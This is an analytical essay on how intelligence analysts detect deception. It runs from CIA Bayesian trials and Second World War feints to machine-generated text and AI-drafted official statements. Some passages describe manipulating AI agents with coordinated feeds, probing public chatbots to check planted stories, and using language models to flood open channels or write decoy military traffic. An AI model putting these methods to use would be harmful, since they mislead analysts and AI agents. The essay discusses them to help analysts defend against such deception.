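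The instruction to "count each source once" can also discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and both followed it almost exactly. When the three reports from each source had unrelated errors, the rule typically gave an answer about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. Both models were closer without the instruction.

Summaries make it harder to see that reports share a source. In an experiment reported in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several AI agents read the same feed and then voted on a rumour. They accepted it more than half the time, and so did a judge model that could read the original material. The researchers recommend that each summary record which fragments support its conclusion and which connections an agent added.

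### The CIA's trials of Bayesian analysis

In 1967 the CIA began testing whether Bayes' rule could improve its analysis. Psychologists had found that people draw weaker conclusions than their own judgements of the evidence imply. Volunteers whose likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for war typically estimated 2 to 1. This caution is a fault when reports are independent, but if they are hidden copies, it may protect an analyst from multiplying their likelihood ratios as though each report were new evidence.

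*A Theorem for Prediction*, by the analyst Zlotnick, describes the first trial, which replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis. The calculation started in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against Soviet missiles going to Cuba, and reached 3 to 1 against by mid-September and even odds by early October. American aircraft photographed the missiles on 14 October. The analysts who assigned the ratios in 1967 knew how the crisis had ended, so the result is weak evidence that the method would have given a warning.

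The trial's most useful lesson was to treat each event, rather than each report, as one piece of evidence. Zlotnick decided on this because counting reports would give too much weight to whatever people reported most often. Several reports of one event counted once and affected only the analyst's estimate *r* of the probability that the event had happened. The formula raised the likelihood ratio to the power *r*. For example, the analysts gave some remarks attributed to a Cuban official a ratio of 1.5 and an *r* of 0.5, so the odds rose by a factor of only 1.5^0.5, or about 1.2.

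Before 1962, the Americans had received more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba from agents and refugees, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. An analyst who thought missiles unlikely would rate such reports as unreliable, so the conclusion would determine how the evidence was rated. Zlotnick proposed asking how much more likely such unconfirmed reports were to appear if missiles were coming than if they were not. The same question works for a flood of machine-generated text. If the flood would probably appear whether or not its claim were true, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, whatever the flood's size.

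The second trial ran during a real crisis. In September 1969, six CIA analysts estimated each week the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China that month. Their first estimates ranged from 20% to 85%. They listed the events that had influenced them, and the organisers merged the overlapping ones. For instance, if one analyst had listed a Soviet "diplomatic probe" of American reactions and another a war-related "contact" between American and Soviet officials, these would have become one event on the merged list. For five of the six analysts, Bayes' rule gave lower probabilities than their own direct estimates, and no attack came.

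In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk valued the method as an accounting system. It showed, for example, that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing irrelevant while another took it as a strong sign of peace. Fisk did not claim that the method had been shown to forecast well, and one peaceful month could not show that.

The CIA later produced regular reports of this kind on North Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East. Analysts who thought that two items overlapped were told to rate only one. Schweitzer reports in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that the calculations moved towards "no war" sooner than intuition did. But none of the wars being assessed broke out in the periods studied, so the reports never showed whether the method could warn of one. Each report took three days or more to reach readers, which was too slow for a crisis. Some analysts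 adjusted their ratings to steer the result, until the organisers stopped putting names on the charts.

Critics objected most to the numbers, because a likelihood ratio of 2 is an opinion but can look like a measurement. Zlotnick replied in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1970) that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, only less visibly. He also acknowledged that, even with numbers, an analyst can explain away a neighbour's troop movements as a bluff, and the evidence then barely changes the odds.

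His earlier paper suggested running the calculation several times with different figures to see whether the conclusion changes. For the six reports, raising the assumed chance of a common origin from 0.1% to 10% lowers the answer from 90% to 21%, so the analyst's time is better spent finding out who wrote the reports than collecting a seventh.

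## Testing for deliberate deception

An analyst who finds that six reports share an origin doesn't yet know whether anyone meant to mislead her, because the origin could be a news agency, a chatbot's mistake or a hostile service. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) defines deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. It describes a deceiver as wanting to shape the target's beliefs, change what the target does, and benefit from the change. An analyst can therefore ask who would gain if her government believed a text and acted on it.

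Accurate text can still deceive. *Deception 101* (Caddell 2004) distinguishes fabrication, which is inventing information, from manipulation, which is presenting true information so that it implies something false. In the month before its country's fleet sails, a hostile intelligence service could use a language model to find, translate and repost a hundred accurate stories about the navy's breakdowns to make the fleet seem unready. Fact-checking would not detect this because every story is true.

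### Telling the victim what he already believes

In the late 1970s the CIA's Office of Research and Development had no experts on deception, so it hired consultants, according to Bruce's *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020). The consultants' 1980 study drew ten maxims from military history and simple mathematics. The US Army's 2019 manual on deception still included them, according to Ryan and Singer's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025).

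The best known is Magruder's principle, named after a Confederate general who tricked Union forces in 1862. The principle is that keeping an opponent in a belief he already has is usually easier than changing his mind. The study tested this on historical cases that the deception scholar Barton Whaley had collected. Deceivers achieved surprise in 106 of the 110 cases where the plan matched the victim's preconceptions (96%), and in 17 of the 21 where it did not (81%). If both kinds of plan worked equally well, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

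The figures support the principle, but deceivers usually succeeded even when they didn't follow it. The success rates for both kinds of plan may be too high, since historians are more likely to write about deceptions that worked. Also, whoever judged what each victim had believed already knew the outcome.

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer (1981) explains why analysts' preconceptions help deceivers. Analysts receive information in small pieces, each too weak on its own to overturn their view. Once they have published a judgement, they and their organisation also have a stake in it. Whaley found some warning of the attack in all 68 cases in an earlier set, but it seldom helped. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to make the Germans distrust one of the agents it had turned, hoping to make the others look more credible. The Germans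 went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

Ryan and Singer give a recent example. Before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine encouraged Russians and its own allies to believe that it could not attack on a large scale.

Language models make it easier to apply Magruder's principle. A deceiver first has to learn what the victim believes, and much of that is public in ministers' speeches, parliamentary hearings and think-tank papers, which a model can summarise in minutes. The false reports a model invents tend to resemble earlier reports, so they will usually fit those beliefs with little effort from the operator.

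Mass-produced text helps a deceiver less when they have to change the victim's mind. Heuer thinks such a deception should open with strong, obvious evidence and follow it quickly with supporting material, because people ignore or forget weak hints that don't fit what they already believe. Even thousands of posts remain weak evidence if the reader has no reason to trust any of them.

### How many channels the deceiver controls

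Another of the ten maxims is Jones's lemma, named after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked on wartime intelligence. According to the lemma, deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but within limits, the victim is more likely to believe a deception if the deceiver controls more of those channels. For example, an impostor can deceive someone more easily by phone than in person, where they must also look convincing.

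Suppose an analyst has ten channels of open text, plus satellite images and intercepts, and each of these twelve sources has an independent 20% chance of exposing a given deception. The chance that the deception stays hidden is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If one operator uses a language model to supply everything in the ten text channels, only the images and intercepts can expose the deception, and the chance that it stays hidden rises to 0.8², or 64%.

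Real cases lie between those figures, because an operator can add posts to a platform but can rarely remove other people's. When the British ran captured German agents, they chose both what the agents reported and what they left out. By contrast, an operator who floods a port town's forums can't silence the dock worker who saw the trucks, although he can make her post harder to find. If flooding cuts each text channel's chance of exposing the deception from 0.2 to 0.05, the deception stays hidden 38% of the time.

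Deceivers have reason to leave things out because, as Heuer notes from psychological research, people put more confidence in a small amount of consistent evidence than in a larger body that includes some contradictions. Contradictions in a large volume of text are therefore useful to an analyst, who should examine them before her software averages them out.

Ryan and Singer observe that companies now sell satellite images and other sensor data that only the richest armed forces used to have. In the example, two more independent channels of that kind would cut the deception's chance of staying hidden from 64% to 41%, but more news sites controlled by the same operator would not change it.

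### Confusing the victim or convincing him

Daniel and colleagues distinguish two types of deception. A-type deception increases ambiguity by giving the victim so many possibilities that he delays or spreads his forces thinly. M-type deception misleads the victim by making him sure of a single falsehood.

The CIA study used a simple game to show what ambiguity is worth. An attacker can strike either of two sites, and the defender can guard only one. If neither knows the other's choice, the attacker finds an undefended site half the time. If the attacker adds a third plausible site, the chance rises to 2/3. With *n* sites it is

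$$P(\text{success})=\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The third site adds 17 percentage points, the fourth adds 8 and the fifth adds 5.

A misleading deception can do better, because an attacker who convinces the defender that the attack will come at the wrong site always succeeds. But in the two-site game, a defender who sees through the lie knows which site to protect. If the defender believes the lie with probability *q*, the attacker succeeds with probability *q*, so lying beats adding a third site only if *q* is above 2/3. If there are already three sites, a defender who sees through the lie must still choose between the other two. The attacker then succeeds with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is 95% when *q* is 0.9.

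The Allies combined ambiguous and misleading deception in 1944. Their overall plan, Bodyguard, threatened Scandinavia, several parts of France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, and helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans. One part of it, Fortitude South, encouraged the Germans to expect the main landing at the Pas de Calais, where Hitler already thought it would come. Strong German units waited there for six weeks after the Normandy landings. Even so, the Germans kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues think misleading deceptions often become ambiguous in this way because prudent commanders prepare for more than one possibility.

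An adversary can now easily flood collection with machine-generated text, which creates ambiguity where text is the main evidence, such as on which side fired first or who holds a village. Flooding is much less useful for hiding where a landing will take place. A false landing site adds to the defender's uncertainty only if he thinks an attack there is possible, and a thousand posts will not persuade him of that if there are no ships near the coast.

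Convincing a victim of one lie still takes physical evidence. For Fortitude South, the Allies built dummy tanks, aircraft and landing craft and sent false radio messages to match. Caddell adds that a dummy tank needs camouflage that looks like a real attempt to hide it but still lets the enemy see it. A language model can help plan this work, but people still have to build the decoys.

When the physical facts are in plain view and the dispute is about intentions, a deceiver may need little more than words. This should worry analysts more than dummy equipment does. In 1941 the Germans could not hide the army they were assembling on the Soviet border, so they presented it as an exercise linked to the invasion of Britain. They also exploited Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come before any attack. They needed no dummies, because the troops were real and the lie concerned only their purpose.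 More images would have confirmed the troops' presence without exposing the lie.

A deceiver also needs feedback, according to another maxim, so that he can correct a story that isn't working. In 1944 the Allies got it by reading German messages. An operator today can count reposts and see which newspapers have picked up a story, but he can't read a classified assessment. He could get a rough substitute by asking public chatbots the analyst's likely question before and after planting his articles. The more the target service's own software resembles those chatbots, the better this test would predict what the analyst's software will say.

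### The deception checklists

Analysts have four checklists, known by the acronyms MOM, POP, MOSES and EVE, for judging whether someone is deceiving them. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits them to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst, and his handbook of analytic techniques. Machine-generated text has made some of the checklists' questions almost useless for open sources.

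| Checklist | What the analyst asks | Value for anonymous open text |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means (MOM) | Who would gain? Can they feed us information? Do they have the resources? | Motive still helps. Almost any state now has the opportunity and means. |
| Past opposition practices (POP) | Has this opponent deceived in this way before? | Helps to set a base rate, but does not separate one text from another. |
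| Manipulability of sources (MOSES) | Could the opponent control or imitate this source? | The answer is nearly always yes. |
| Evaluation of evidence (EVE) | Does the account fit the other evidence? Is anything missing? | Still useful, mostly when the other evidence is not text. |

A question helps detect deception only if deceptive and honest sources tend to get different answers. Suppose that analysts ask whether a source could be manipulated, and that they used to answer "yes" for 90% of planted sources and 30% of honest ones. A "yes" then had a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of deception, and a "no" had a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. If the figures are now 99% and 97%, a "yes" has a ratio of 1.02, which is almost no evidence of deception. A "no" would still be evidence of honesty, but analysts will hardly ever get one. This is the larger loss, because they can no longer use the question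 to clear honest sources.

Analysts can test for deliberate deception by asking whether the source has ever reported something that hurt the suspected deceiver, and whether the deceiver would lose anything if exposed. A throwaway account fails both tests, but a correspondent whose newspaper would sack her for inventing a story passes at least the second.

Asking what evidence is missing remains useful because a deceiver can't easily write a text for every gap. Heuer suggests imagining that the enemy really is planning something, listing what an observer could expect to see, and asking why some of it is absent. Without help, people are bad at noticing what is missing. In an experiment he describes, even experts failed to notice that researchers had removed branches from a diagram of the ways a system could fail.

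### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer also argued that analysts tend to test evidence against the one explanation they already favour, and forget that it may fit others equally well. His remedy became analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations as columns of a table and the evidence as rows, then marks how consistent each item is with each explanation. She sets aside items that fit every explanation equally. She then adds up only the marks for inconsistency, and the explanation with the fewest ranks first.

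Bruce credits ACH with a success in March 1990. American intelligence had reported a fire at a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and the plant seemed to be out of action. An analyst who had just taken the CIA's course on deception used ACH and concluded that the Libyans had staged the fire. They had painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent ambulances, while the plant went on producing. An analyst who gives "staged fire" its own column in the matrix can see that smoke and ambulances fit both a real fire and a staged one, so they can't settle which it was.

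The experiments are much less encouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, randomly divided 50 British analysts into two groups and trained one group in ACH before the test. Every analyst judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, so the correct probabilities could be calculated with Bayes' rule. The ACH group's probabilities were marginally less accurate than the other group's. They were also less coherent, meaning they strayed further from the rules for how probabilities must add up.

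The trial is a weaker test because the two groups worked in similar ways. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied the analysts' written working and found that four in five of the untrained analysts had drawn up a similar table unprompted, and that most of the trained ones had ignored the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence.

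Other tests found similar results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) found that ACH reduced the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, but only among participants who were not analysts. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case after teaching some about ACH and the rest about bias in general. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and they gave similar ratings of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the ACH table. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) used evidence that varied in reliability, as real reports do, and again found that ACH did not make judgments more coherent.

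None of these experiments included an opponent who planted evidence. They also gave participants the explanations to compare, so they could not show whether ACH prompts analysts to think of deception, which may have been its main contribution at Rabta. Rabta, however, is a single case chosen by an advocate of deception analysis. The experiments are a good reason not to take probabilities from ACH, but a weaker reason to stop using its table.

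The scoring in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has a clear fault, which is that it ignores evidence supporting an explanation. Suppose four of five items strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, while explanation B has almost no support and one mild contradiction. ACH ranks B first. Dhami and colleagues add that the method can depart from Bayes' rule when some explanations were much more likely than others from the start.

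Machine text makes this worse. If an operator plants forty posts denying that an attack is coming and the analyst enters each as a row, she records forty marks against the hypothesis of an attack. She can avoid this by using one row for all the posts from the same origin and by replacing the marks with likelihood ratios.

### Reassuring posts before an attack

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a neighbouring state will attack next month at 5%. Hundreds of posts then appear from the state's port towns. They mention sailors going on leave and families planning holidays, and one complains that half the ships are broken. Taken at face value, the posts make an attack less likely.

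The analyst estimates the probability of seeing such posts in each case. If the neighbour is planning an attack, she puts it at 0.9, because the planners will order the posts if nobody writes them unprompted. If the neighbour is not planning one, she puts it at 0.6, because people may well write such posts anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds of an attack rise from 1:19 to 1.5:19, and the probability rises from 5% to about 7%.

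The reassuring posts raise the estimated probability of an attack from 5% to 7%. The size of the increase matters much less than the fact that the probability did not fall. An analyst who overlooked deception might have given the posts only a 0.3 probability of appearing if an attack were coming. Her likelihood ratio would have been 0.5, and her estimate would have dropped to 2.6%. Another five hundred posts from the same operator should not change the careful analyst's 7% estimate, because they share an origin with the first posts.

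On the same figures, finding no posts would be more reassuring than finding hundreds of cheerful ones, because silence has a ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and would lower the estimate to 1.3%. But a deceiver who knew that analysts reasoned this way would plant posts only about as often as they appear in peacetime. The ratio would then be close to 1 for both posts and silence, and the analyst could learn almost nothing from either.

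### Costly signals and indices

To justify lowering her estimate, the analyst needs evidence that an attacker would find hard to supply. Such evidence is called a costly signal, an act or message that would be hard to produce if it were false. Suppose satellite images show that the neighbour has put its landing ships into dry dock. She thinks the probability of this is 0.02 if an attack is planned for next month and 0.3 if it is not. The ratio is 1/15, so her estimate falls from 7% to about 0.5%.

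Docking the ships is a credible signal because an attacker loses more by it than a peaceful government does. Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to either government. A peaceful government loses 2 units by docking, since its ships needed repairs anyway, while an attacker loses 50 because it gives up its chance to invade. Only the peaceful government gains by docking. Both will post reassurances, because doing so costs them almost nothing. Language models have made text cheaper for honest and dishonest governments alike, which removes whatever small difference existed when a deceiver had to pay hundreds of fluent writers.

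Some text can still harm its source if it is false. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished signals that are expensive to send, such as moving troops, from signals that harm a government only if it breaks its word. A minister can easily promise on television not to attack, but may lose allies and voters if the promise turns out to be a lie, whether or not a model drafted it. An anonymous post in the same words doesn't carry this risk because nobody can be held to it.

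The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He defined signals as statements or actions whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note. A liar can send them as easily as an honest government. Indices are statements or actions that observers believe are tied to a state's capabilities or intentions, so they carry some evidence in themselves. An overheard private conversation is an index if the speakers did not expect a listener, but speakers who know someone is listening can stage one.

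Machine writing has turned several indices into signals. The number of posts from a port town used to be an index of local opinion, because no ministry could easily write them all. Spelling mistakes, dialect and varied style were indices of separate human authors. An operator can now produce all of these with a model, so analysts who still treat them as indices will mistake generated text for the views of real people.

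Physical indices are harder to fake, but it can be done, as the burned tyres at Rabta show. Deception becomes more difficult when the deceiver has to fake the readings of several independent sensors at once. Painted burn marks may look real in a photograph, but a plant that is still producing goes on using power and receiving deliveries.

### Suspecting everything

In November 1977 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt announced that he was willing to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that this was most likely a deception to hide preparations for an attack. Sadat made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. The analysts were right not to take the announcement on trust, since he could easily have made it without meaning it. The visit was stronger evidence that he was sincere, because by going he enraged much of the Arab world.

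Whaley's cases suggest that such mistakes are common. He found ten in which detailed military plans reached the enemy before an attack. The victims believed all five sets of plans that were fake and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. The sample is small, but it fits another of the ten maxims, that people distrust an apparent windfall even though genuine leaks often happen in improbable ways.

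Heuer offers several reasons why analysts see deception where there is none. Famous deceptions are easier to remember than the many occasions when nobody tried one. People also prefer to explain events as the result of a plan rather than confusion, and deception is a very orderly plan. The worst problem is that an analyst can make almost any evidence fit deception. An analyst who suspects a defector can take an accurate story as a sign that the enemy prepared him well, and an inaccurate one as a sign that he is lying.

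The CIA made this mistake with Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1964. James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, came to believe in a Soviet "master plot" of deception, and officers suspected that Nosenko was part of it. The agency confined him for more than three years before clearing him. Bruce blames the excesses of the period on an exaggerated picture of Soviet deception. Those excesses also led many of the agency's operations officers to resist any work on strategic deception into the 1980s, because they associated it with Angleton.

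General suspicion also helps preserve false beliefs. If an analyst gives every item a likelihood ratio of 1 because it might be planted, her estimate never changes. If she rejects only some items, Heuer warns, they will probably be the ones that contradict what she already thinks. Most deceivers try to reinforce what their victim already thinks, so she will reject true items and keep planted ones. An intelligence service that ignored all open text would be in the same position, and a hostile operator could cause this just by letting it discover a few of his fakes.

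Tests can also flag more honest sources than deceptive ones when deception is rare. Suppose 2% of an agency's sources are deceptive, and its tests flag 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 sources, the tests would flag 16 deceptive and 98 honest ones, so about six in seven accusations would be wrong. An agency that cut off every flagged source would lose mostly honest ones.

An analyst can guard against Angleton's error by holding a theory of deception to the same standard as any other explanation. Before accepting it, she writes down who controls the channel, what decision the deceiver wants, and what observation would count against the theory. She might suspect, for example, that the navy is planting the port-town posts to keep her government from moving its own ships. If the landing ships then go into dry dock and stay there, she should give up the theory, because explaining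 the dry dock as part of the plot would mean she was no longer testing it.

Failing to test for deception is also dangerous. Bruce cites a study of 161 deception cases between 1914 and 1972, which found that states rarely attempt deception but succeed more than 90% of the time when they do. He also reviewed eight major American intelligence failures, from Pearl Harbor to Iraq's supposed weapons, and found that deception contributed to six. He argues that specialists should test for deception because analysts with other duties seldom develop the expertise. American agencies have twice set up specialist units, under directors who cared about the subject, and let them decline both times.

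Part of the reason is that exposing a deception embarrasses colleagues. The analyst who exposed the Rabta fire as a deception also showed that the agency had already told its readers something false.

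## Reading intercepted messages and official statements that a machine helped write

An analyst who learns little from anonymous posts can turn to intercepted messages and official statements. Officials now use language models to draft both. This seldom changes who sent a text or what the sender has promised, but it does change the wording, from which analysts have traditionally drawn many of their conclusions.

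### Why analysts trust intercepts

Analysts trust intercepts more than public text partly because the sender believes they are private. Another reason is that an armed force sends huge numbers of dull messages in regular patterns, which an adversary would struggle to fake. For example, a division reports its strength every morning, orders bread and spare parts, and complains about late post.

Traffic analysis, the study of who contacts whom, when, how often and from where, helps even when nobody can read the messages. If a headquarters that usually exchanges 50 messages a day with a port suddenly exchanges 400, something has probably changed there, whatever the messages contain.

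### Private messages that a model drafted

Suppose a depot commander types into a chatbot, "tell HQ the fuel's fine, maybe a bit short next week." The chatbot writes, "Fuel stocks are fully sufficient to support current operations, with a minor shortfall possible next week," and the commander glances at it and sends it. He thinks the message is private and he isn't lying, but an analyst who intercepts it may take "current operations" as evidence that an operation is under way, even though the chatbot added that phrase.

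A sender's belief that a message is private still makes its main point credible, but no longer makes each word credible. The analyst can rely most on facts that the commander had to supply, such as quantities, dates and the names of units. She should give little weight to adjectives and tone, which used to show that a writer was angry, hurried or unsure. She also has to check the details, because a busy sender may approve a number that the model invented.

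The official's instruction to the chatbot would be better evidence than the finished message, because it shows what he wanted to say. Some officials put sensitive material into commercial chatbots. A Russian preprint on AI in diplomacy, *Искусственный интеллект на службе цифровой дипломатии* (2026), cites a Politico report that the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency uploaded documents marked "For Official Use Only" to ChatGPT in July 2025. Officials who realise that a company may keep what they type could become more guarded, which would weaken the argument from privacy.

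Stolen reports may also be machine-written. Recorded Future found that China's military and defence industry have built tools that generate intelligence reports, though it could not tell how widely officers use them. It also warned that models built to follow Communist Party ideology could make Chinese analysis less objective. If a stolen report confidently repeats the party line, the confident tone may come from the model. The analyst needs to find out whether any commander read the report or acted on it.

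### Agents that message each other

When a depot's AI agent orders fuel from a supplier's agent, no person writes either message, so the argument from privacy doesn't apply. The exchange shows what data the agents received and how people configured them.

An order for 400 tonnes of fuel might come from a general's decision, or from a software agent that reorders whenever the tanks are half empty. The analyst can compare it with earlier orders. If the agent has always ordered at the half-empty mark, another order at that level is routine, but one placed when the tanks are nearly full suggests that somebody intervened.

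AI agents also make the volume of traffic harder to interpret. One decision can set off a hundred automatic confirmations, and a software update can double the number of messages overnight. Analysts therefore need a new baseline for normal traffic after each change in an adversary's systems, and they should count decisions instead of messages.

Public evidence about AI agents in intelligence work consists mostly of forecasts. In *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, a student project at the US Army War College, Jackson, Richardson and colleagues (2024) expected foreign services to use chatbots to screen thousands of potential recruits and pass the promising ones to a human officer. They thought it very likely that by 2033 chatbots would recruit other chatbots without human involvement. They acknowledged that they were not experts in the subject. If their forecasts are right,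 a service could spend months cultivating a "source" that is another service's software.

### Decoy traffic and the army group that didn't exist

Language models greatly reduce the time needed to write messages for a fake military unit. Suppose an imaginary division has to send 300 readable messages a day for 60 days. At three minutes each, people would need 900 hours to write all 18,000. A model could write them in an afternoon and keep details consistent throughout, such as an invented quartermaster's complaints.

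The radio deception for Fortitude South, the 1944 feint towards the Pas de Calais, needed much more than words to be believable. The Allies created a notional invasion force in south-east England, the First United States Army Group, and named General George Patton as its commander. Some of its units were real and later fought in Normandy, while others existed only on paper.

German listeners paid attention to how a unit used its radios as well as to what it said. American and British signals units therefore transmitted on behalf of headquarters that didn't exist, using realistic call signs and procedures. Daniel and colleagues note that wartime deception planners often borrowed regular military personnel to generate false radio traffic. The army could have used these trained people elsewhere.

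The imaginary units had to come on the air when they supposedly arrived, and then train and move like real ones. They also had to stay on the air after 6 June 1944, because the story was that the main attack was still to come.

Listeners can find a transmitter by taking bearings on it from several places, so the radios had to be where the units were supposed to be. General Montgomery's real headquarters was near Portsmouth, too far west for the cover story, so signals staff sent its traffic by landline to Kent and transmitted it from there.

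**Double agents.** Radio traffic could suggest that an army group existed, but spies could explain its purpose. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British codenamed Garbo, sent the Germans reports from 27 sub-agents whom he and his British handler had invented. Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer codenamed Brutus, claimed to work at Patton's headquarters. Three days after the landings, Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion. Roger Hesketh, a British officer who worked on the deception and later wrote its internal history, credited the double agents with most of the deception's success.

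The Allies also spread rumours and bombed the Calais area, as Daniel and colleagues describe. The bombing used aircraft that could have attacked other targets.

A model could now write for all 27 of Garbo's invented informants, and software could schedule the transmissions, but neither could put radios in Kent. Satellites can now locate transmitters, so a force that exists only in text is easier to expose if it should be using military radio. Mobile phone traffic is easier to fake, but the phones still have to move between a barracks and a port as soldiers' phones would.

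Machine-generated text also helps a deceiver only on channels he thinks the adversary can read, such as open radio, commercial phones or a hacked mailbox. If the adversary can't break a cipher, the decoy messages sent in it can be random characters, as they could before language models. Before trusting a large number of readable messages, an analyst should therefore ask whether the sender knows her service can read that channel.

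### How much official writing machines draft

Official statements are not protected by privacy, but they have an identifiable author, and analysts have long studied their exact wording. Several studies have measured how often language models now help write such statements.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran the detector Pangram on 3,068 public documents from six Chinese and four American official sources. They compared documents from 2021 with ones published between 2024 and 25 April 2026, and averaged the share of each document that Pangram flagged. The table compares their results with those of two studies of other official writing.

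| Documents | Measure | Start | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN country teams' press releases (Liang and colleagues) | Text that models wrote or modified | 3.1%, early 2023 | 13.7%, third quarter of 2024 |
| Swedish parliamentary motions (Suvanto and colleagues) | Motions flagged as a whole | 0.03%, 2021–22 | 6.5%, 2025–26 |
| Chinese official sources (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | Average share of text flagged | Near zero, 2021 | 7%, early 2026 |
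| American official sources (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | Average share of text flagged | Near zero, 2021 | 5%, early 2026 |

The averages for the two countries are too uncertain to rank, with likely ranges of 2% to 12% for China and 1% to 11% for the United States. Individual sources differ more. The figure was 13% for the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and 10% for *Military Review*, a US Army journal in which serving officers write about doctrine. The White House science office showed no sign of machine writing, but the 2026 sample contained only five of its documents.

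Within one source, the type of document seems to matter. Pangram flagged all of a Cyberspace Administration commentary praising new digital services for foreign visitors as machine generated, but none of a short notice about an online competition. The results for Chinese text also depend heavily on Pangram's own claims about its accuracy in that language, and Pangram helped fund the study.

These figures probably understate the use of models. According to the press release for the published version of the UN study, Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*, the method has trouble detecting machine text that people have heavily edited, and important statements usually go through several editors. Surveys give much higher numbers because they count any use. The figure in Castro (2026), *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*, comes from a Google-sponsored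 survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries.

Researchers have studied diplomatic writing less. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Harvard's Belfer Center, 2025) describes AI as already drafting speeches and sorting consular email. According to the Russian preprint, Britain's Foreign Office told Parliament in September 2025 that it used AI for translation, document sorting and data analysis. The preprint's researchers also ran five free detectors on 18 Telegram posts from early 2026, half from Russia's foreign ministry and half from the US State Department. The scores ranged from 0% to 25%, and the detectors disagreed about the same channel. The researchers concluded that people had probably written most of the posts, but so few short texts can't settle the question.

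American agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

### Inferring plans from propaganda

During the Second World War, a team at the US Federal Communications Commission studied German radio and newspapers to work out what Germany's leaders were planning. The political scientist Alexander George later compared the team's conclusions with captured German records. In *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956) he tried to set out the reasoning that had worked.

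In 1943 German propaganda promised retaliation for the bombing of German cities, and the Allies had to decide whether the promise was based on a new weapon. According to a review in the CIA's files, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, British analysts assumed that propagandists would not deliberately mislead their own people about German power. They also reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would avoid promising retaliation more than about three months before Germany could deliver it, and they used that limit to estimate when the Germans expected to have the weapon ready. Germany did have a new weapon, the V-1 flying bomb, which first hit London in June 1944.

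The American analysts missed what German propaganda showed about North Africa before the Allies landed there in 1942. Nobody had briefed them to look for German concern about the region, so they kept searching for signs of worry about a landing in northern Europe. The review also notes that a government may avoid giving itself away by skipping the propaganda that would normally precede an attack, which no briefing can fix.

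The method often depends on slight changes in wording and on differences between what a government tells different audiences. These are the features a language model is most likely to alter by accident.

### Graded warnings in Chinese statements

China's government has used a more formal code. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) describes how China issues higher-ranking official statements as a dispute gets worse. From lowest to highest, its official protests are a remark at a foreign ministry press briefing, a spokesman's statement, a statement from the ministry itself and a statement from the government. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has its own ranking, with editorials above "commentator" articles. Godwin and Miller also list nine groups of warning phrases in rising order, from "playing with fire" to "if we are attacked, we will certainly counterattack".

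The border crisis with Vietnam shows both ladders in use.

| Date | Issued as | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1978 | Foreign ministry protest | China has "exercised the greatest restraint and forbearance" |
| 10 November | *People's Daily* editorial | Vietnam should not "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings" |
| 13 December | Foreign ministry protest | "There is a limit to China's forbearance and restraint" |
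| 25 December | *People's Daily* editorial | "Don't complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance" |
| 17 February 1979 | Government statement | China is "forced to counterattack" |

Godwin and Miller take the November editorial as a sign that China was prepared to use force and the December one as a sign that it had decided to. Chinese troops attacked 54 days after the December editorial.

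The phrases don't predict war by themselves. The study lists four crises in which the warnings preceded major fighting and five in which they did not, four of them over Taiwan. In 1999 the warnings over Taiwan reached their highest level since the Cold War, but China did not attack.

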